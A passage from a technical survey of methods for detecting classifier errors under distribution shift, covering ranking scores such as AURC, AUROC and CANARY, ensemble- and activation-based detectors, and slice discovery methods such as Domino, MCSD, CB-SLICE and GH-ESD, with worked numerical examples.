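| 3 | .88 | right | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | .81 | right | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | .75 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | .71 | wrong | 33% | 0% |
| 7 | .66 | right | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | .60 | right | 25% | 13% |
| 9 | .58 | wrong | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | .52 | right | 30% | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average of the risk column. For $n$ predictions sorted from the highest score to the lowest,

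$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\neq y_i]$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the network's prediction and $y_i$ the right label. Lower is better, and the drawings give 0.279. Even a perfect ranking gives 0.065, because anyone who accepts more than seven of these predictions has to accept a wrong one. The excess AURC, or e-AURC, subtracts this unavoidable part and leaves 0.214. Papers often multiply it by 1,000, which makes it 214.

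Confident errors raise the e-AURC most. The error at .92 adds to the risk at nine of the ten coverage levels. If a better score moved that drawing to the bottom of the list and left the others in order, the e-AURC would fall from 0.214 to 0.063.

Another common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The ten drawings contain 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and confidence puts 11 of them in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.52. If the error with confidence .92 were ranked last instead, the AUROC would be 0.81.

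Jaeger and colleagues warn against using AUROC to compare methods that retrain the network. Retraining changes which predictions are wrong, so a method can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. They recommend AURC because it also counts the network's errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, prefer e-AURC because they want to measure the ranking alone. When different scores are compared on the same fixed network, AURC and e-AURC differ by a constant, so both rank the scores the same way.

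e-AURC is only partly comparable across networks with different accuracies, although Shin and Kim describe it as comparable. A random ranking has an average AURC equal to the network's error rate, so on ten predictions its average e-AURC is 0.235 for a network that makes three errors and 0.09 for a network that makes one, even though the ranking is equally useless in both cases.

These measures don't determine where the company should put the threshold. At a threshold of .80, it accepts the predictions for four of the ten drawings, and one of those predictions is wrong. The company can measure the risk at .80 on its validation photographs, but the risk on drawings may be much higher.

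### Plain confidence against purpose-built scores

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that compares scores from four lines of research that had each used their own measures and data. The scores include the entropy of the network's output and several based on dropout, computed by running the network 50 times with random units switched off. Another is ConfidNet, an added network that learns to predict the probability of the true class. The benchmark covers tissue slides from other hospitals, animals at new camera locations, unfamiliar subgroups, corrupted photographs and classes absent from training. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall, which Jaeger and colleagues took as a sign that researchers had been evaluating new scores badly.

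Shin and Kim (2026) found that confidence was still hard to beat. They compared it with 18 other scores that need no retraining, using networks trained on ImageNet. They tested each network on 77 shifted datasets: 75 sets of digitally corrupted photographs, a set of photographs that networks find especially hard (ImageNet-A), and a set of artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). On ViT-B/16, none of the 18 had a lower average e-AURC than confidence. On ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4, the only one that did was a version of SIRC that combines confidence with a measure computed from the network's features.

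Some quantities that help estimate accuracy on a whole dataset are poor at ranking individual predictions. Peng and colleagues found that average energy rises as fog lowers accuracy, but in Shin and Kim's test on ViT-B/16, energy had a worse average e-AURC than confidence (98 against 58, both multiplied by 1,000). On the same network, the distance to the nearest training features had an AUROC of 0.49, slightly worse than a random ranking.

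These averages mostly reflect corrupted photographs, since only two of the 77 datasets are natural shifts. The renditions are closest to the company's drawings, and on them a score called fDBD, which measures how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes, beat confidence on all five main networks. Over all 77 datasets, however, fDBD was worse than confidence on all five. A company would need to know that its inputs were drawings and not blurred photographs before choosing fDBD.

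### Asking several networks

Several networks together provide information that a single network's confidence does not. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017, which average the probabilities from several networks trained with different random seeds. Suppose the deployed network gives the drawing it got wrong a probability of .92 for "dog", and four others give it .50, .40, .38 and .30. The average is .50, which would put this drawing below the other nine if their scores stayed the same.

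An ensemble can't reveal a network's error when its members make the same mistake, and members trained on the same data often do. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train the ensemble in rounds to try to make its members disagree with the network where the network is wrong.

1. Train an ensemble on the source data, using the unlabelled target inputs too if the training method allows it.
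2. Flag each target input on which the ensemble's majority vote differs from the network's prediction.
3. Give each flagged input the majority vote as a provisional label, called a pseudo-label.
4. Train a new ensemble on the source data and the pseudo-labelled inputs, with a small weight on the latter, and flag again.

After the last round, the flagged inputs are the suspected errors, and the share of unflagged inputs estimates the network's accuracy. Detectron also trains other models to disagree with the network, but on the whole target batch, whereas Chen and colleagues do so only on suspected errors.

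Even if some pseudo-labels are wrong, the correct ones make the next ensemble more accurate, so it may find errors that the previous one missed. Chen and colleagues also observed that the members of a new ensemble agree more on the pseudo-labelled inputs and disagree more on the rest. This disagreement helps to detect errors on objects that no member can recognise, because scattered guesses rarely produce a majority for the network's answer.

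Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds most errors and flags few correct predictions under three conditions: the members are usually right where the network is right, they mostly disagree with it on inputs already flagged, and on its remaining errors they are either right or disagree with one another. The first condition limits the false flags. For example, if the members are wrong on an average of 2% of the inputs that the network gets right, and the method flags an input when more than 30% of the members disagree with the network, it can flag at most 2/30, or about 7%, of the network's correct predictions. If it flagged more, the average would exceed 2%.

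Chen and colleagues call the conditions mild and say they require no explicit assumption about the target distribution. But the condition on the remaining errors is an assumption about the right labels, and unlabelled data can't confirm it. If every ensemble member calls a husky a wolf, the ensemble is neither right nor diverse, and the method doesn't flag the husky.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions on 59 image and text tasks and report better results than earlier methods for both accuracy estimation and error detection. On iWildCam, one version cut the error of the accuracy estimate by at least 70% and raised the F1 score for error detection by at least 4.7%. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. The method needs the training data and new rounds of training for every target dataset, so someone who has only the finished network cannot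 use it.

### CANARY, step by step

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, adds a second signal to confidence without training any network. Its premise is that confidence compresses everything the network computes about an input into one number, so inputs with very different features can have the same confidence. ViT-B/16, for example, computes 768 features for each image.

1. **Residual.** Collect the features from the second-to-last layer for all training images that the network classifies correctly. Principal component analysis finds the 512 directions along which these features vary most. Remove the part of each feature vector that lies along them:

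$$r(x)=(I-VV^\top)(\phi(x)-\mu)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu$ is the average feature vector, the columns of $V$ are the 512 directions, and $r(x)$ is the residual.

2. **Distance.** For a new image, compare its residual with those of the correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The distance to the 100th nearest is $d(x)$. If the network calls a drawing a dog, a large distance means that the drawing's residual is unlike those of dogs in the training data.

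3. **Percentiles.** Confidence and distance are on different scales, so compare each with its values on the correctly classified validation images. The percentile $s_r$ is the share of these images with a greater distance, and $s_m$ is the share whose confidence is no higher than the new image's. Both are high for a typical, confident prediction.

4. **Fusion.** Combine the two with a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

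$$S(x)=w\ln s_m(x)+(1-w)\ln s_r(x)$$

   Choose the $w$ that gives the highest AUROC on validation data, and keep it fixed for every target.

The weight $w$ can change which drawing a person checks first. Suppose drawing A has $s_m$ = .60 and $s_r$ = .05, so the network is fairly confident but the features are unusual for the predicted class. Drawing B has $s_m$ = .40 and $s_r$ = .50. With $w$ = .70, A scores −1.26 and B −0.85, so A looks more suspicious. With $w$ = .95, A scores −0.64 and B −0.91, so B looks more suspicious.

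Shin and Kim justify the first step by arguing that the main directions separate the classes, which confidence already reflects. Their tests suggest that the step has little effect on the result, since removing anywhere from none to 90% of the directions changed the fused AUROC by at most 0.0021 on the five main networks. Removing 512 of 768 directions does reduce storage, to 256 numbers per training image. Comparing with the predicted class instead of the whole training set mattered more under natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, comparing with the predicted class helped every network, while comparing with the whole set made ViT-B/16 worse than confidence alone.

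### Where CANARY helps

On e-AURC, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of 385 shift conditions, each pairing one of the five main networks with one of the 77 datasets. Its largest loss was 0.1, with all e-AURC values multiplied by 1,000. None of the 18 other scores was as dependable. SIRC's residual version matched or beat confidence in 289 conditions and lost by up to 15 in the rest, and fDBD matched or beat it in 53 and lost by up to 26.

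The gains depend on how well confidence already ranks the network's errors on source data. The table lists the networks from best ranking to worst. The last five columns show e-AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | AUROC of confidence, source | Confidence, all 77 | CANARY, all 77 | Confidence, renditions | CANARY, renditions | fDBD, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 114.6 | 113.5 | 94.1 |
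| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 126.9 | 121.4 | 107.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 109.3 | 91.8 | 78.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 128.3 | 102.4 | 91.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 87.5 | 78.0 | 140.4 | 108.9 | 100.4 |

The average gain rises from a negligible 0.4 on ViT-B/16 to 9.5 on EfficientNet-B4, while the validation weight on confidence falls from .95 to .70. To check that the network's design wasn't responsible, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training. The version whose confidence ranked its errors less well on source data gained 0.42 AUROC points, and the other gained 0.08. A company can therefore use its validation photographs to judge whether CANARY is worth adding. Shin and Kim present this relationship as an empirical pattern, without proof.

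The count of 382 conditions is weak evidence about drawings, because 375 of the 385 conditions are corrupted photographs. On renditions, fDBD beat CANARY and CANARY beat confidence on every network. On ImageNet-A, the hardest set, confidence ranked only 55% to 70% of right-wrong pairs correctly, depending on the network, and CANARY ranked 56% to 71% correctly. CANARY's main advantage is that it hardly ever ranks predictions worse than confidence does, which is useful to someone who doesn't know what the shift will look like.

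Shin and Kim point out that CANARY can't detect an error if the input is typical of the wrong class. If a husky's features look like those of the wolves in the training set, both its confidence and its distance will indicate that "wolf" is correct. The method also needs the features of the training images, which take up about 0.6 gigabytes for ImageNet on ViT-B/16, and it adds about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

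### Comparing the network with a corrected copy

A low CANARY score doesn't explain what went wrong, but *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) detects errors in a way that also suggests a reason. The method assumes that networks often fail because they rely on features that happen to go with a class, such as the background, instead of the features that define it. It therefore trains a second version of the network to use the defining features and treats disagreement between the two versions as a sign of error.

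Subramanyam and colleagues look for wrong predictions by comparing the original network with a second one, which they train on labelled source images. The second network reuses the original's early layers, and its final layer places each image in the space that CLIP uses to match images with text. The language model GPT-3 lists visible attributes for each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for a cat. The second network scores each class by the average or maximum similarity between the image and the descriptions of that class's attributes. For a new image, Subramanyam and colleagues measure the disagreement between the two networks' probabilities and treat the original's prediction as probably wrong if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold on the validation set, as average thresholded confidence does.

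DECIDER was tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose training images usually show water birds over water and land birds over land. Its failure recall, the share of wrong predictions it flagged, was 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best baseline, the entropy of the network's output. Its success recall, the share of correct predictions it did not flag, was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for entropy. If a network were wrong on 200 of 1,000 photographs, DECIDER would flag 121 of the errors and 114 correct predictions, while entropy would flag 98 errors and 158 correct predictions.

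On Waterbirds and two other datasets, DECIDER also did better than disagreement among five networks trained from different seeds. This would be expected if all five learn the same shortcut from the same photographs. Using CLIP alone in place of the second network gave poor results. Subramanyam and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's features differing so much from the original network's that many disagreements are unrelated to errors.

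Subramanyam and colleagues also trained on DomainNet's "Real" images and tested on cartoons, sketches, paintings and infographics, which is almost exactly the company's problem. In that test, DECIDER had a higher failure recall than the best baseline. Failure recall alone is weak evidence, because a detector can raise it by flagging more predictions. For corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, success recall is also available. DECIDER's failure recall on these was 0.84, but its success recall was only 0.55, so it flagged almost half of the correct predictions.

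Whether the average or the maximum works better depends on the dataset. The maximum did better on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the average caught 54% of the errors, compared with 44% for the maximum and 43% for the best baseline. A user without labelled target data doesn't know which to pick. The quality of the attribute lists matters too. When Subramanyam and colleagues removed five attributes from every class on Waterbirds, failure recall fell to 0.49, the same as the baseline's, though success recall stayed slightly higher.

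To explain an error, Subramanyam and colleagues give each attribute a weight and adjust the weights until the second network's probabilities match the original's. If an attribute's weight has to fall, they infer that the original network neglected that attribute. For example, when the original network classified a cat as a dog, the weight on "thin whiskers" fell. Their evidence consists of examples like this one. The procedure identifies which attributes account for the difference between the two networks' outputs, but it doesn't examine what the original network computed. They also exclude concept shift.

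### Reading errors from the network's activations

Other detectors use information from inside the network. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that mark tumours in medical scans. It counts a scan as a failure if the network's marking overlaps too little with the experts' marking.

They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionaries have 1,536 patterns, or concepts, per layer and were most effective with a sparsity setting of 8. They named a concept after an annotated structure if the two overlapped enough in location, and two radiologists agreed with all the names they were shown. Failures activated fewer concepts than successes did, and activated them more weakly. In one example, a concept for "tumor" was strongly active in a success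 but hardly active in a failure, while concepts for the surrounding anatomy were active in both.

Ma and colleagues trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict the network's failures from the concepts in six of its layers. They used labelled failures from PI-CAI, a collection of prostate scans from three Dutch medical centres, then applied the classifier unchanged to Prostate158, a separate collection of 158 scans. There its AUROC was 0.74, while scores based on the network's output probabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.53, about chance level.

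The signal did carry over to unseen data, but the comparison with the output scores favours the concepts. The concept classifier learned from labelled failures, while the output scores used no labels, so a classifier trained on the outputs for the same labelled scans would have been a fairer baseline. Both datasets also contain prostate scans, and the researchers train separate autoencoders for each type of cancer. At an AUROC of 0.74, about a quarter of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction are still ranked in the wrong order.

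The concepts that the classifier ranks as most important concern tumours and the edges of the prostate. A radiologist can learn more from this ranking than from a low confidence score. Ma and colleagues caution that the method identifies concepts that occur with failures, not necessarily ones that cause them. Some of the most predictive concepts also have no meaning that people can name.

A detector trained on one kind of failure may not recognise another. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A black rectangle over part of the image cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. The classifier identified the steps shortly before a failure with an AUROC of 0.97 on episodes with this rectangle and 0.69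 on episodes with a jittering camera.

Even the first figure is optimistic, because the training and test episodes shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. Mahato and Ren state that their results don't show prediction on independent episodes. When they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, the classifier raised an average of 3.3 warnings per undisturbed episode, so many that a person watching the robot would soon ignore them.

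*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) uses a much narrower test. The method computes the frequency content and other statistics of activations at five points in the network, then trains a small network to predict errors from them. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 over three runs, which scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96. All the main results come from CIFAR-10, and the test covers ordinary errors on its validation images, with no distribution shift.

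The baselines are also suspiciously weak. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 in Arunan's test, while Shin and Kim measured 0.88 for a standard network on unshifted CIFAR-100 images. Removing the frequency features raised the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96, so the results don't establish that the frequency content reveals the errors.

### Predicting whether a language model is right

An activation can correlate with errors without affecting the model's answer, and the correlation may disappear when the data change. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only features that play a causal role in the answer. Its tasks include manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

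Suppose a language model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. It may represent two internal variables, whether the price exceeds the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and then combine them. Huang and colleagues propose two ways to use such variables. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model forms the variables on a given input. Value probing reads the variables' values and uses them to predict whether the answer is correct.

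Both methods had high AUROCs on inputs like those used to develop them. On shifted inputs, they outperformed methods that choose features without regard to their causal role, which supports the idea that causal features hold up better under shift. However, the approach requires someone to have already worked out which variables the model uses for the task, as in related research on circuits, the small subgraphs of a network that produce a given behaviour.

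Without that knowledge, activations may be less useful than confidence. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks entrants to predict whether a language model that solved a mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. The organisers tested two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right half the time. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached up to 58% accuracy, and one that used confidence signals from the model's written reasoning reached up to 69%. The reported margins of 7.5 and 10 points overlap, so it is uncertain whether the confidence signals are better.

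## Finding groups of errors in labelled validation data

Scores for single predictions don't show what the wrong predictions have in common, so several methods automatically search for slices of the data where errors cluster. These methods need correct labels to identify errors, so the company has to run them on its validation photographs. A shift to drawings may change which slices fail.

Searching for groups of errors can reveal that a network relies on an unlabelled feature. For example, some networks that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These networks often make mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. Results by class don't reveal this group of errors because the images aren't labelled for drains.

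### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal definition of slice discovery. A method receives a trained classifier $h$ and a set of labelled examples. It returns $\hat k$ slicing functions

$$\psi^{(j)}:\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{Y}\to\{0,1\},\qquad j=1,\dots,\hat k$$

Each function takes an input and its correct label, and outputs 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if not. For a slice to be useful, the classifier must do worse on it than on the other data by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$, and the slice must be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept a person would recognise.

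If the true slices $S^{(u)}$ are known, the method succeeds when each of them has a slicing function $\psi^{(v)}$ with

$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1\mid\psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big)>\beta$$

For $\beta$ = 0.8, more than 80% of the images the function selects must belong to the true slice, but the function doesn't have to find the whole slice. For example, if the network fails on 500 night photographs, a function that selects ten of them and nothing else meets the condition.

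The labelled examples should come from the validation set because a modern network usually fits its training data almost perfectly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the few remaining training errors are much less informative about how the network will do on new inputs. But a validation set may be too small. If the company's network classifies 95% of 5,000 validation photographs correctly, the search has 250 errors to work with, which is fewer than one per class on average across DomainNet's 345 classes.

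### How Domino finds a slice

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs only the classifier's predictions and has three steps.

1. **Embed.** Convert each validation image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a vision-language model, which for ordinary photographs is CLIP. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, and so do texts that describe them.
2. **Slice.** Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters. Each cluster $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the data, a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the classifier's predictions. The fit maximises

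$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j}p_j\,\mathcal{N}(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction, and $\mu_j$ and $\Sigma_j$ are the centre and spread of cluster $j$.

3. **Describe.** Average the embeddings in the slice, subtract the average embedding of its most common class, and return the phrase from a large list whose embedding best matches the difference.

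The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the errors count relative to the images' appearance. Suppose the network calls a dog on a sofa a cat, and the photograph's embedding is three times as likely under a cluster of dogs in general as under a cluster of dogs on sofas. The network calls 4% of the first cluster cats and 60% of the second. If the clusters are equally large and contain only dogs, then at $\gamma=1$ the general cluster gets a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and the sofa cluster gets 1 × 0.60 = 0.60, so the photograph belongs to the sofa cluster with a probability of 83%. At $\gamma=0$ the predictions don't count, and the probability is 25%.

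The subtraction in the third step removes what the whole class has in common. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for "dog" and one for "sofa". If the slice averages (0.9, 0.6) and all dogs average (0.9, 0.1), the difference is (0, 0.5), which matches "sofa". Without the subtraction, the best match would be "dog", and the company already knows that the images show dogs.

### How often Domino finds a planted slice

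To measure recovery, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which they knew the slice in advance. The data came from ImageNet, CelebA's photographs of faces, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity. They planted slices of three types:

- **Rare slices** contain a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in training.
- **Correlation slices** arise from a shortcut, such as skies that usually appear with birds. The network then makes mistakes on skies without birds.
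- **Noisy label slices** contain a subclass with 1% to 30% wrong labels.

They trained a network on each dataset and kept the case if accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than on the rest of the data. A trained network may have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of those would appear to have failed. For some cases they therefore simulated the predictions and scattered all other errors at random.

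Domino identified the planted slice in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods identified it in at most 23%. On natural images, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy label slices. The name was among the first ten phrases in roughly half of the cases.

Methods are usually scored by precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most strongly assigned to a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. Only the best-matching discovered slice counts, so a method that returns one correct slice and nineteen meaningless ones scores as well as a method that returns only the correct one, although a person would have to look through all twenty.

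The embeddings account for part of Domino's advantage. With simulated predictions on natural images, CLIP gave an average precision-at-10 of 0.57, 9 points more than BiT, an image-only network. With trained networks, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. That gap was much smaller on correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a network that relies on a shortcut probably represents it internally.

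The mixture model helped on rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, where its precision-at-10 of 0.64 was about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices, it did worse than a much simpler method, which groups images that have the same correct label and the same prediction, such as all cats classified as dogs. The simpler method probably did better because a shortcut produces one type of error. If the network uses grass to recognise dogs, many of the cats it classifies as dogs will be on grass.

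### High loss and neighbour graphs

Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, predates Domino and searches for a dense region of the embedding space where the network's loss is high. Training minimises this loss, which is large for confident mistakes. Spotlight doesn't use the type of error, so one region can mix several kinds of failure.

Yu and colleagues also use the loss, but their search maximises coherence as well. They embed the images with a pretrained model and link each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The manifold compactness of a slice is the number of links between its images, divided by its number of images. If each image in a slice has ten neighbours and on average six of them are also in the slice, the compactness is 6.

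The method, MCSD, gives every image $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i l_i+\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

Here $l_i$ is the loss, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets the importance of coherence, and $\alpha$, which sets the largest share of the data the slice may contain. The images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another slice, one removes these images and repeats the search.

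Suppose $\lambda$ = 0.5 and the slice has room for one more image. An image with a loss of 3 and no links to the slice would add 3 to the total. An image with a loss of 0.5 and eight links to the slice would add 0.5 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5, so the search adds the second image.

Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three older methods on the 886 publicly available cases from Domino's benchmark. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, also clusters embeddings while taking errors into account. The table shows precision-at-10 as a percentage.

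| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence because the method maximises compactness. The precision figures are more informative, since they depend on test-image slice labels that the method isn't given.

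Because MCSD needs only a loss for each input, it works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a network that detects objects in driving scenes. The slices for pedestrians and for traffic lights both consisted of night images. Average precision, a measure of detection quality, was 53.8% on the pedestrian slice and 71.4% overall. On CelebA, a network recognised blond hair in 76.4% of blond people but in only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice, where all the sampled images showed men. Accuracy on Domino's slice was similar, at 34.6%, but only somewhat more than half of its sampled images showed men. MCSD doesn't describe its slices in words, so a person still has to look at the images and name the pattern.

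### Explaining errors with the network's own concepts

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no information about how the classifier reached its answer. CB-SLICE, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. A wrong class prediction must therefore come from a wrong concept or from the way the network combines the concepts.

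CB-SLICE uses only the validation images that the network got wrong.

1. **Find the concepts behind the errors.** For each image and concept $i$, set the concept to absent and then to present, and measure how much the class probabilities change:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the probability the network gives the concept, $\hat y$ is the network's original distribution over classes, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The method keeps the concepts with the highest average score for each class.

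2. **Cluster the errors.** Fit a mixture model to the logits of these concepts. Two extra terms push images in the same cluster to share both their true and their predicted concepts.
3. **Explain each cluster.** Change each concept again and measure how much the image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords, together with whether the network predicted them correctly.

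In the Waterbirds dataset, Konforti and colleagues found a group of land birds that a network had mistaken for water birds and wrongly predicted to be "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are water birds, including all of those in front of a lake. The background, which researchers usually blame for errors on Waterbirds, doesn't explain the errors alone, because the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

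The second finding comes from a task in which a network adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. One slice contained pairs where the network misread the 3 on the right as a 2 and output 5 instead of 6. Nobody had planted this weakness. In another slice, the network correctly classified both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Almost all pairs of ones in training were red, and this slice contained the few that were not. Fixing the first error requires more varied images of the digit 3, while fixing the second requires more pairs of ones that aren't red.

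The table compares precision-at-10 for CB-SLICE and Domino on concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together.

| Data | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA, recognising a person's sex | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs indoors and outdoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Spotlight scored 0.13 or less on all four. Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from leaving out the images that the network classified correctly, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. If a planted group makes up 5% of the photographs but half of the errors, ten errors picked at random would score about 0.5. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the concepts add.

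The explanations are harder to compare because the evidence is a handful of examples. In one example, a slice of women's faces, Domino's procedure returned the keyword "man". Bias-to-Text, another method that explains errors with keywords, returned "native".

CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model and a label for every concept on every training image. On Waterbirds, that means 112 concepts for parts of the bird, plus the background. A company whose network has a different design would have to train a second network, which may make different errors, or build a bottleneck on top of the existing one, which Konforti and colleagues note is possible. They also note that incomplete or noisy concept labels may make the method less effective.

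### Testing hypotheses stated in words

Other methods start from a description of a possible failure and check it against the data. HiBug2 tags images with attributes, such as lighting or colour, and searches for combinations of tags that are associated with errors. LADDER and Bias-to-Text use language models or keywords to propose what the errors have in common.

GH-ESD, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to object detection, where a network locates objects in an image, and to segmentation, where it outlines them. A network can miss just one of ten objects in a photograph, so a slice has to consist of objects rather than whole images.

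1. **Propose.** Give a large language model a short description of the task and ask it for likely causes of failure, such as a bicycle at night. Separately, have a vision-language model describe regions in a sample of images, and let the language model turn recurring properties into further hypotheses.
2. **Match.** For every object, ask the vision-language model whether the hypothesis applies. The score is its probability for "yes" relative to "no".
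3. **Verify.** Keep the objects with a score above 0.5 and sort them by score. Within a window that slides along this order, fit a line to the errors against the scores. Accept the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

The last step accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected very distant cars, for which the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars hidden behind trees to decide.

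A group's error rate can rise with the score even if the group is no worse than average. If the error rate rises steadily from 5% at a score of 0.5 to 20% at a score of 1, the slope is 0.3, and the hypothesis passes even if the network errs on 25% of all objects. Zhang and colleagues chose the trend because error rates vary so much between groups that a fixed limit is hard to set. On their benchmark, the trend improved the F1 score of the accepted hypotheses by an average of 3.7% compared with a fixed limit.

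This benchmark contains about 12,000 images, for which experts defined 21 groups of detection errors and 21 of segmentation errors. On the detection part, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the experts' groups, and a language model judged that 74% of the hypotheses matched a group. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, which covered 71% of the groups, but only 36% of the combinations matched one. Combinations of tags can't easily express relations between objects, such as a person partly hiding a bicycle.

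The benchmark makes the task easier than it is in real use. Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the expert groups with correct ones, so every remaining error belongs to a group that someone has already described.

Domino can't handle detection, but the two methods were compared on image classification. The table shows precision-at-10. In the NICO++ columns, a shortcut links object and context in 75% or 95% of the training images.

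| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair | NICO++, 75% | NICO++, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Bias-to-Text | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Domino has a perfect score on Waterbirds here but 0.62 in the comparison with CB-SLICE. One likely reason for the difference is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation set, where bird type and background are not linked, with images from the training set, where they are. This leaves few examples of the groups a method has to find. The lower figure is probably closer to what the company can expect, because its validation photographs come from the same distribution as its training data.

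### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

All the benchmarks above had known answers. In practice, a user has to look at a set of images, guess what they have in common and decide what to do. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often the guess is right.

They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random samples of images in which the network had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, the students looked at up to 20 images, described a group on which they thought the network did badly and marked the images that fitted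 their description.

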